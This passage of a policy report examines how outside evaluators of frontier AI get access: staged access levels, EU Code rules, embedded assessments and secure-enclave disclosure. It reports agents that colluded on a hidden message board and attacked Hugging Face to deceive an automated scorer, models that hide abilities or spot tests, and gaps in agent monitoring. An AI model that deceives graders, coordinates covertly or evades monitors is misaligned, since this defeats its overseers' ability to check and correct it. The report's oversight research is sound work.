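| Safety measures | List of safeguards, filter design and performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on employee access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
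| Suitable for | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues summarise the levels as black-box access with minimal information (AL1), grey-box access with substantial information (AL2), and white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). But the information doesn't increase evenly from one level to the next. Evaluators at AL1 already learn how the safety filters work and how often they fail, because they can't judge a safeguard from its name alone. At AL2 they learn nothing more about training data. They receive most of the sensitive paperwork, including full test transcripts and the make-up of the dataset, only at AL3.

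Charnock and colleagues list at least 20 business days for both of the first two levels, AL1 and AL2, yet they describe AL1 evaluators as having too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones. A company adopting the scheme would have to decide whether AL1 is a quick check or a month's work, which would greatly affect the cost.

The line between AL2 and AL3 is also unclear. Both suit large jumps in capability, and AL3 applies in particular when the decision to release the model depends on the evaluation. But an evaluation would have little point if the company would release the model whatever the evaluators found. Charnock and colleagues leave it to future work to determine what level of risk, or what kind of test, calls for deeper access. They also mention that privacy-preserving tools may let evaluators work with a model's internals securely, which is a practical reason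 to use AL3.

They consider AL2 clearly feasible. Companies had already offered some customers or researchers fine-tuning, log-probabilities and some control over sampling, and OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters. AL3 was more experimental. As of January 2026, the evidence that white-box methods uncover hidden behaviour came from models whose weights anyone can download, and external evaluators had not piloted these methods on closed models.

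Shared levels would at least let evaluators and companies use the same words for the same access. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, matches types of access for private evaluators with the security risks each type creates and the controls that might contain them. RUSI also recommends common black-, grey- and white-box tiers, and warns against letting security concerns get in the way of safety-critical evaluations.

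### What "appropriate" access means in the EU

Charnock and colleagues designed their levels partly to interpret the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code offers developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models a voluntary way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that those duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

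Appendix 3 of the Code sets out what internal and external testing teams should receive. They should get information such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results, "as appropriate" for the risk and the method of testing. They should also have adequate access to the model, which may include its activations, gradients and chain of thought, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives a minimum of 20 business days as an example of enough time to test for most risks with most methods, but a new kind of test might need longer.

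The Code also limits what the company can learn from the evaluators. A company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could train a model to do well on those questions, and the evaluators could not use them again.

How much information a company must give depends heavily on the word "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A company can meet this definition through "best practice", "the state of the art" or a more innovative method. Best practice means the methods that developers accept as best, and the state of the art means the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. Charnock and colleagues interpret these three standards as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and they warn that meeting one of the first two may not be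 enough to comply with the Code.

The Code's opening principles support a fairly strict reading. They call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, as supporters of staging want, but they also say that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. If AL2 is the state of the art, it should be the usual starting point, and a company that offers only AL1 should have to explain why that is enough.

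The match also depends on what companies have been willing to share. Charnock and colleagues set the same level of training data disclosure at AL1 and AL2 because no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more, even though they thought developers could probably manage the risks of doing so. As a result, companies' reluctance to disclose keeps the standard that applies to them lower. But the Code's definition of the state of the art includes research as well as company practice, so an evaluator could argue that methods already proven on open models belong in AL2.

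### AEF-1 and the AI Assurance Levels

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, whatever stage a model is at. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary of the standard, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are evaluating and, where relevant, should receive the system prompt, information about training, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the standard, tries to meet the access condition by testing versions as close as possible to the one the company will release, with the same tools and safeguards.

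Under AEF-1, the minimum access depends on what the evaluators want to find out. Suppose a low-risk model receives a minor update, and the evaluators have to judge whether customers could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. They need fine-tuning access to answer this, but AL1 does not include it. AEF-1 recommends that evaluators get this access whenever users can fine-tune the model.

Brundage and colleagues base their proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on how confident the public can be in an audit's conclusion. The proposal appeared alongside the launch of AVERI, Brundage's institute, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

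| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, chain of thought, raw token scores, some documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Some internals, samples of training records and data, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
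| AAL-3, high | Several years | All model internals and training data, any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, full access for several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

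The two sets of levels don't correspond, despite the similar names. Auditors at AAL-1 can see raw token scores, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for higher ALs. Auditors at AAL-2 interview staff and read records of decisions, which none of the ALs include. The ALs also describe access for evaluating a particular release, while the AALs mostly describe audits of a company.

That difference matters when a leading developer releases a minor update. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 may be enough. Brundage and colleagues would still want the company audited at AAL-2, because it may have riskier models elsewhere, such as a research model that only employees can use. They call judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system "portfolio blindness". The ALs are more useful for deciding how to test a product, but they suit internal use poorly because a company may never plan a release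 that would trigger an evaluation.

### An example: a minor update and a capability jump

Suppose a company sells a model called Larch 4, which has already had a full review. It now wants to release Larch 4.1, which answers faster and makes fewer arithmetic mistakes. The company gives outside evaluators AL1 access.

The evaluators ask both versions 500 questions about virology, with refusal training removed. Larch 4 gets 41% right and Larch 4.1 gets 42%, so the model's ability on these questions has hardly changed. The chain of thought contains no sign that the model is holding back. The system prompt helps the evaluators identify which refusals come from the company's instructions, and they learn from the filter's error rates that it misses 3 in 100 dangerous requests. The company also says its own tests found nothing to contradict these results. The evaluators still don't know how the company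 ran those tests or how much virology the training data contains, but the information they have is probably enough for a small update.

A year later the company trains Larch 5, which gets 68% on the same questions. This increase moves the review to AL2, and the evaluators can now study rare answers. They calculate from log-probabilities that Larch 5 would give a particular dangerous instruction once in 50,000 attempts, so a million similar requests from customers would produce it about 20 times.

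They also fine-tune the model on a few hundred harmless laboratory protocols, and its score rises to 80%, so the original score understated what a determined user could get from the model. The evaluators learn from the company's description of its methods that it gave the model one attempt per question and no search tool, so they repeat the test with ten attempts and a search tool. They can also tell from the filters' responses whether a filter or the model itself stopped a dangerous answer.

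The company decides that it will release Larch 5 only if the evaluators are satisfied with the safeguards, and moves the review to AL3. The evaluators train a detector on the model's activations and find signs that the model recognises some of their questions as tests. They also find in the company's transcripts that its own testers got a nearly complete protocol in 2 of 40 sessions. The summary had counted both sessions as failures because of a small error that a trained biologist would have corrected.

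The breakdown of the training data suggests a cause for the jump. The share of virology had doubled, and the data filter had missed hazardous papers in several languages. The company can use this to decide what to remove before training the next model. Using the safety filters' thresholds, the evaluators can also estimate how many legitimate requests stricter filters would block.

### The circularity objection

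In this example, a simple test revealed the jump and triggered the later stages. If Larch 5 had hidden its ability and scored 42%, the company might have treated it as another minor update. The evaluators would have stayed at AL1, without the activations and transcripts that could have revealed the problem. Evaluators may need the information withheld at one stage to detect the risk that would justify moving to the next.

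If evaluators get more information only about models that the first tests flag, they will be much better at correcting false alarms than missed dangers. Suppose 10 out of 100 new models are dangerous and the first tests catch 7 of them. The other 3 stay at the lowest stage, where nothing prompts anyone to look again. But if the tests wrongly flag a safe model, the evaluators get more information and can correct the mistake.

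Supporters of staging can't dismiss the problem as theoretical. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Brundage and colleagues would make access proportional to how risky a company's systems are thought to be before the audit, but that estimate could also be wrong if black-box tests missed a backdoor.

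One reply is to base each stage of release on facts that don't depend on the model's test performance. The EU Code already requires companies to run light tests at trigger points during a model's life, which they can define by training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. They must then assess the model more deeply if the results of tests, monitoring or incidents warrant it. These duties concern assessment, but a company could use similar triggers to release information to outsiders. A new source of training data or a new training method could trigger the next stage even if test scores didn't change. Such triggers are crude, since some large training runs will produce harmless models and some small changes will matter a great deal.

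Another reply is to start at a high level and require a reason to move to a lower one, as the Code's preference for the state of the art implies. A model that hides its abilities would then be tested with AL2 methods from the beginning. This protects better, but it gives up much of the saving that made staging attractive, and a model might still hide something that only AL3 methods can find.

A company could also choose some minor updates at random for a full AL3 review. This would show roughly how often the light reviews miss something, but it would take many reviews. Even if 30 random reviews all found no problems, the true rate of dangerous updates could plausibly be close to 1 in 10. Random checks would therefore work better as a deterrent to careless classification than as proof that the lower stages are safe.

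The objection is strongest against schemes in which test results alone decide the stage. It is weaker if the default stage is high and facts about training can also trigger a move to the next stage, but a company that makes both changes will do deep reviews fairly often.

### Who decides the stage

A good rule can still fail if developers apply it to themselves. Under most voluntary arrangements, the developer decides whether its new model is a minor update or a major advance. It has reasons to call it a minor update, because a light review costs less, exposes fewer secrets and is less likely to delay the launch.

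The EU Code has this weakness in one important place. A company can skip external evaluation for a particular risk if it judges its model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It then also doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access after release to test for that risk. It can also skip external evaluation if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

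The Code restricts the first exemption. The new model's scores on quick, up-to-date tests must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the model to cause harm, and must know of no change in the model's design or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. It must also leave a wide enough safety margin for what it doesn't know.

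The reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The first option offers some protection against a company reaching a much more dangerous model through small updates, each compared only with the previous one, without a full assessment. The second option is weaker because an older model may never have had an external evaluation of the kind the Code now requires.

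The EU's AI Office can check some of these choices. Companies must show it, on request, why they relied on best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. This should discourage obviously bad classifications, but the office may not ask until after the model is on sale. The quick tests used to justify an exemption could also miss the hidden abilities described in the circularity objection.

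A better arrangement would let someone other than the developer move evaluators to a stage where they receive more information. A regulator could do this, or the contract could give evaluators the right to request more information and report any refusal. Brundage and colleagues go further at AAL-3, where auditors can examine any system, process or decision. Evaluators with the power to move themselves to a later stage might use it too often, since they bear little of the burden. To limit this, the parties could require a written reason for each request and have an independent person settle disputes in time for the launch date.

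### Whether one scale can fit every evaluation

A single scale also gives evaluators more of everything as the risk rises, when they may need one sensitive item and have little use for the rest. When METR evaluated GPT-5, for example, it needed to know whether training had taught the model to keep certain thoughts out of its written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues include techniques for keeping a model's reasoning faithful in their wider list of useful information, but none of their three levels lists them, so a company could provide everything under AL3 without answering METR's question.

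A company also can't always make up for withholding one thing by offering more of another. Charnock and colleagues suggest some partial trades, such as using log-probabilities to save time, since they give precise results from fewer samples, or giving deeper model access when a company won't share much about training. But they conclude that the kinds of access don't appear to be substitutes. For example, an evaluator with the complete dataset may still be unable to find a backdoor through black-box access alone, and one with every activation may not have time to analyse them in three days.

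They propose treating the lists as a menu from which a company can choose a different combination for each release. This makes the scheme more useful to an evaluator who knows what to ask for, but it makes a statement such as "we gave evaluators AL2 access" much less informative, because readers no longer know what that access included.

The claim an evaluation has to support should determine what access and information evaluators receive, as AEF-1 suggests. If a company wants to say that customers can't fine-tune away its safeguards, evaluators need to fine-tune the model, even if it is only a minor update. If the company wants to say that a model isn't hiding its abilities, evaluators probably need access to the model's internals and an account of how the company trained its written reasoning. The published report can separately list the model access, information and time that evaluators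 received, along with anything they asked for and didn't get.

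## The case for employee-like access throughout development

Evaluators can't check some safety claims by testing a model, however much access to it they have. For example, a company might claim that it would notice if one of its own AI agents sabotaged an experiment. Whether that is true depends on which agents the company watches, what it permits them to do, and whether anyone reads the alerts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outsiders should check such claims by working inside the company, with much the same access as its staff. They call this an embedded assessment. Two of them also worked on the access levels AL1 to AL3, which are meant for evaluating a release, whereas embedded evaluators would study the company's day-to-day practices.

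### Risks inside the company

The agents that developers use internally may have fewer safeguards than the public versions. Some help train and monitor other models, and some can reach model weights or start training runs. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

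A company's figures can also mislead outsiders even when they are accurate. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, high coverage of one kind of activity is little evidence of high coverage of another, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack. An evaluator who could see which activities the monitors covered might have noticed the gap. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

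The monitors are usually AI models that read records of what agents have done and flag suspicious ones for review. Running the best monitor on everything would cost too much, so companies tend to use cheap monitors widely and stronger ones for riskier work. This system can fail if no monitor checks the harmful action, if a monitor checks it but doesn't detect the harm, or if the alert reaches a person too late.

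Suppose monitors cover 95% of harmful actions, flag 80% of those they cover, and staff respond in time to 75% of the resulting alerts. The company would stop 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 57% of harmful actions, so quoting any one of the three figures alone would overstate the system's effectiveness.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to examine monitoring, the security controls that should contain an agent when monitoring fails, and model alignment. The alignment work would include assessing training runs and testing whether today's methods are likely to keep working on more capable models. Evaluators might, for instance, ask the company's alignment researchers whether they expect their techniques to still be reliable in three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready if not.

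### Parity and the presumption of disclosure

Access parity means that an evaluator sees what an employee doing the same risk assessment would see. If a member of the safety team can open the incident log, read the relevant messaging channel and ask an engineer to demonstrate a monitor, the evaluator can too. For work on alignment, Charnock and colleagues compare the evaluator with a senior alignment researcher, who may well see more than that employee. The access still has to be relevant to the subject of the assessment, so someone testing agent monitoring would have no claim to product plans or salaries.

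Evaluators will also need information that neither side anticipated when signing the contract. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that the company grant any request for relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with the evaluator. If a log contains customers' private messages, for example, the company could explain this and offer a version without them. Saying only that the log is sensitive would not be specific enough to discuss.

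This presumption of disclosure requires the company to justify any refusal, so it largely avoids the circularity objection to staged disclosure. It does not settle who decides whether a reason for refusal is good enough. Under a voluntary contract, the company probably decides in practice, though the evaluator can describe the limits on its access in its public report.

Parity also limits evaluators to whatever access the company allows its own staff. A company that keeps its safety team away from a sensitive project could keep evaluators away too and still claim parity. The comparison with a senior researcher helps only if such a researcher has access to the project.

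### Systems, staff and documents

Embedded evaluators would gather information through infrastructure, personnel and documentation. Charnock and colleagues expect most assessments to need all three, because evaluators can use each to catch errors in what they learn from the others.

**Infrastructure** means the working systems: monitors, sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain agents), training environments and internal models. An evaluator with access to these can stage a harmless imitation of bad behaviour and see whether it triggers an alert. This can reveal faults that the company hasn't documented because it doesn't know about them. Some of these faults arise when two systems interact, even if each works properly when engineers test it alone. Live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work, so the company may need to label the evaluator's activity in advance.

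Evaluators can interview staff, send them questionnaires, watch demonstrations and attend meetings. Someone who reviews alerts might mention that the queue grows every weekend, or that colleagues ignore one kind of alert because it is usually wrong. A written policy is unlikely to include either fact, and a live test during the week might miss both. In meetings, evaluators can see whether managers follow the company's procedures when deciding whether to deploy a model.

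**Documentation** records past events that tests and conversations can't reliably reconstruct. Evaluators can use incident logs and old transcripts to see how often agents misbehaved and how long people took to respond. They can also read the company's own tests of its monitors and judge whether the attacks were too weak to show that the monitors work. Companies have a legal reason to be cautious about sharing documents, because a court may order an outsider to hand them over. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

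In the example of the 57% system, live tests would give evaluators the best estimate of how much the monitors cover and recognise. Evaluators would need access to the logs and the reviewers to learn whether people respond in time.

### Whether on-site access is safer

Charnock and colleagues argue that access at a developer's offices can be both more secure and deeper than remote access. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who steals them can use them, as happened with METR's key to public models. If stolen credentials gave deep access to an unreleased model, the thief might copy its weights or remove its safeguards. In an office, the evaluator can work on a company laptop that logs every action, in a room from which nobody may take files.

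Other fields already use such arrangements. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors get workstations in a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts may have to read the other side's source code on a secured computer, where each inspection is logged and they cannot take copies away.

The argument for deeper access is mostly practical. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote evaluators, but it changes those systems constantly, and the evaluators would struggle to tell whether the copy still matched. On site, they can test the systems themselves and ask the builders about an odd result the same day.

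The security argument is strongest when evaluators would see the same material whether they worked inside or outside the company, because locked rooms and company laptops then protect it better against outside thieves. But embedded evaluators see more in total, and controls on laptops don't limit what they remember. The controls can also weaken the assessment, because a company that logs every file an evaluator opens can tell what the evaluator suspects. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over evaluators' access and notes could undermine their independence.

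### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

METR tried embedded assessment on a small scale in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks on site red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring, attacking it to find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. Some agent activity was not monitored at all, and the monitors could miss harmful behaviour in the activity they did cover. METR called one weakness "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed one of the gaps less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

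METR did not give a remote evaluator the same task, so the pilot can't show how much the access added. The remark about the non-obvious weakness is the best evidence that the access mattered. The access also made quick repairs more likely than a review on paper would have, since the evaluator could show staff the fault in the system they were running.

The pilot had a narrow scope. METR's account doesn't mention any assessment of how staff reviewed and escalated alerts, so it offers no evidence about the last of the three figures in the example above. It also doesn't describe a procedure for escalating a serious finding if Anthropic had refused to act on it. The two organisations treated the work as a single engagement and had only tentative plans for a follow-up, although monitoring systems change quickly enough for the findings to go out of date.

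OpenAI later allowed a similar exercise. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had also found new vulnerabilities. Since one or two people could find new weaknesses at two leading companies in three weeks, more probably remain.

### Six days at OpenAI

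The investigation of the Hugging Face breach instead aimed to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published their analysis on 26 August. Fortune (2026) reported that it was 91 pages long, while OpenAI's own account was 37.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received test tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, so that they could deceive it.

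OpenAI had planned to host the investigators on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice. The extra time changed the evidence considerably. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection overrepresented attackers, so it couldn't show what share of the agents on the board took part. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Excluding overlap between the two sets, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

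To check whether the records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the records captured a little over 90% because many transcripts had gaps. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case they found was a small and obvious test. An outsider who had received only a finished summary could not have made these checks.

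Nine OpenAI researchers answered the investigators' questions, including some about how the company had put the datasets together. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them around $400,000 worth of free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. They needed the model because nobody could read that much material in six days.

The investigators relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol to interpret the evidence, although the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies, but doubted that they would have detected any.

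The evaluators also could not query the prototype behind about 95% of the agents. With access, they might have given it a similar but solvable task, for example, to see whether it still tried to cheat. Without it, they could describe what the agents did and read the agents' stated reasons, but could not test those explanations by changing the circumstances. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. If so, the evaluators had the same access to the model as employees and still lacked something important, which suggests that parity with employees should be a minimum and that some investigations need more.

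Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. The scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. The investigators had access to people and documents, but no direct access to the infrastructure data, so they had to request each dataset. By the standard Charnock and colleagues propose, the investigation was only a partial embedded assessment.

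### What the chief executives promised, and what exists

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the main commitment to employee-like access in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes his pledge to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". Amodei promised these evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk assessors. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei asked every frontier company to do the same and said that Anthropic would start on its own.

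Sam Altman of OpenAI then also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, which does not commit either company to anything.

Anthropic has kept part of its promise by admitting a METR team in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It was also in early talks to bring in evaluators from Hugging Face, which another developer's agents have attacked.

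The consultancy Accenture will also supply evaluators. Its AI business, Faculty, will lead work on testing models, their alignment and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That could add many evaluators, but the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded work include avoiding significant commercial ties to the developer. Whether Accenture meets that condition may depend on how much of the money passes between the two companies.

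The three-week exercise at OpenAI reported in October is evidence that access continued after the Hugging Face investigation, but a fixed visit is less than the ongoing presence Amodei promised. In September, Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so two companies could use "employee-like access" to mean quite different arrangements.

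### Incidental exposure to secrets

An evaluator working in a company's office may overhear a conversation about an unreleased product, or see a message about a training method while searching a channel for messages about an incident. Staff also say things over lunch that they would leave out of a document. The company can't screen this information in advance, as it can the files it sends to a remote evaluator.

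Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can seat evaluators away from unrelated teams, restrict their accounts to relevant systems, log their activity and screen anything they take out. Contracts can also delay evaluators from joining a competitor. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival directly.

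The comparison is partly fair, but a company can't operate without trusting its employees, while evaluators add to the number of people who know its secrets. Separation also has a drawback. Evaluators benefit from being on site partly because they come across things they didn't know to ask about, and restrictions that protect irrelevant secrets may also hide relevant ones. The company can reasonably keep evaluators away from product strategy and customer accounts, but it has a weaker case for keeping them away from the teams that train and run the models under assessment.

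### Staff who censor themselves

Employees may avoid discussing a failure in front of an outside evaluator, or move the discussion to a channel the evaluator can't see. They might fear for their jobs, feel loyal to colleagues or worry about a lawsuit. The evaluator could then attend every official meeting and still be misled.

Evaluators can counter this to some extent by comparing what staff tell them with the logs and their own tests. If staff call a monitor reliable but it misses half of the staged attacks, the evaluators know to keep asking. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that evaluators without a permanent presence at the company make unannounced visits, so that the company has less time to prepare.

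Embedding can also make some people more candid. Employees may tell an evaluator about a concern they haven't raised with management, particularly in an informal conversation. This probably depends on whether they trust the evaluator to protect them. Nobody has yet published a comparison of what staff tell embedded and remote evaluators, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

### Evaluators who grow close to their hosts

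Evaluators who share an office with company staff for a year may become friends with them, and some will hope for a job at the company. Either could lead them to soften a finding, even without pressure from management. SE Gyges argues that METR already has this problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

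Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest, that organisations rotate the people they embed, and that colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. Under rotation, new evaluators must learn the company's systems from scratch, and knowledge of those systems is one of the main reasons for evaluators to stay. Outside review lets experienced evaluators stay, but does little if their whole organisation depends on the company's goodwill. Banning anyone with past connections would exclude much of the small group of people able to do the work.

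Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and better working relations between evaluators and hosts would not change that. An evaluator who finds a serious fault can't order the company to fix it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators report first to a named senior employee, then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would eventually add a government body for the most serious cases, but they acknowledge that this may be difficult to arrange while companies can decline to take part.

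Resident inspectors in other industries have the authority that embedded evaluators lack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, keeps staff on site at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Amodei cited the banking example as a precedent. It shows that inspectors can work among commercial secrets for years while the business keeps running, though regulators there also worry about inspectors who grow too close to their hosts. But a bank can't remove its examiners after a critical report. METR's team has similar access to the premises without similar power, so the precedent is much better evidence that embedding is practical than that voluntary embedding can hold a company to account.

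### Too few qualified people

Embedded evaluators need to understand frontier models, security and how a large organisation works, and those who assess alignment should be roughly as skilled as the company's senior researchers. Few people outside the developers are that skilled. If each of the six companies in the White House accord hosted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 such people at once, and more to allow for rotation.

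Funding is growing faster than expertise. METR reported in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, and Accenture's investment is far larger. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned in remarks cited by EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. AI can do some of the reading, as it did at OpenAI, but the investigators there had trouble checking its work and would have trusted a capable human researcher more.

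Standard contracts and a company liaison would reduce the time evaluators spend on arrangements. Charnock and colleagues think the pace of change already justifies a continuous presence at frontier companies, because a monitor that works in March may not cover the agents a company uses in June. Where evaluators can't yet manage that, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews that last as long as the questions require, with further visits after serious incidents or major changes. They expect this scrutiny to be much less complete, since nobody from outside is watching between reviews.

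## The case for answering evaluators' questions without showing them the secrets

An embedded evaluator can find out how much virology a model's training data contains by looking at the data. Some computer scientists and economists think that looking is often unnecessary, because the evaluator only needs a figure they can trust, and a computer could calculate one without any outsider reading the data.

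An attestation also gives the evaluator an answer without the evidence, but the evaluator has to take the company's word for it. Under this proposal, the evaluator would write or approve the program that produces the answer and receive proof that this program had run, but would retain little information beyond the answer afterwards.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they see it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, describe how this problem affects a whole market. Buyers who can't inspect the information offer an average price, so the sellers with the best information leave. The average then falls, and the process can continue until only worthless information is for sale.

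Developers and evaluators have a similar problem, because evaluators often can't tell whether a training record matters for safety until they have read it, and then they can't unlearn it. A developer that worries about leaks will offer a summary instead of the record. If every developer does this, the public has little reason to believe one company's safety claims over another's, and a careful company gets little credit.

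Evaluators have an easier problem than the buyers in Arrow's example in one way. Buyers want to use the information, but evaluators mostly want a conclusion about it, so the secret may never have to leave the company. But Arrow's sellers want buyers to learn the truth about a good product, while a developer with a dangerous model may prefer that nobody learns the truth, however well a technology protects its secrets.

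### The model in *NDAI*

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, turn Arrow's paradox into a game between an inventor and an investor, and then change the game by adding secure hardware. (The name combines NDA, a non-disclosure agreement, with AI.) An invention is worth *v* if the investor backs it. The inventor could develop it alone for a fraction *a* of that value. The investor won't pay without seeing something, so the inventor chooses how much to disclose, an amount *d* between zero and *v*. The investor then either pays a price *P* or takes the disclosed part for nothing:

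| | Inventor receives | Investor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pays | P + a(v − d) | d − P |
| Investor takes it | a(v − d) | d |

The investor is always better off by exactly *P* if it takes the invention. The inventor expects this, so they disclose nothing and develop the invention alone, earning *av*. If the invention is worth $8 million with backing and *a* is one half, the inventor gets $4 million, the investor gets nothing, and the other $4 million is lost.

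In the second version, both sides hand the negotiation to software agents inside a secure enclave, which is isolated hardware that runs only the agreed code. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget. The inventor's agent reveals the whole invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over how to divide the invention's value. If both agents accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor; otherwise, it deletes everything.

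Because the investor can no longer take the invention without paying, the inventor has no reason to hold back information. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gains from the deal equally, which gives the inventor a share of (1 + a)/2. In the example, the inventor's share is three quarters, or $6 million, and the investor keeps $2 million. Both do better than before, and full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

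The result depends on the secret being worth less than it would cost someone to steal it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. If each provider's breach has an independent chance *p* of detection, all *k* escape with probability (1 − p)^k and share the secret's value. Otherwise each pays a penalty *C*. Collusion doesn't pay as long as

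v ≤ k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k

With a 20% chance of detection, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth a quarter of the penalty, while three can hold one worth about 2.9 times the penalty. For a model worth $10 billion, each of the three would have to face a penalty of about $3.5 billion. If the secret is worth more than the providers can safely hold, the inventor discloses only part of it.

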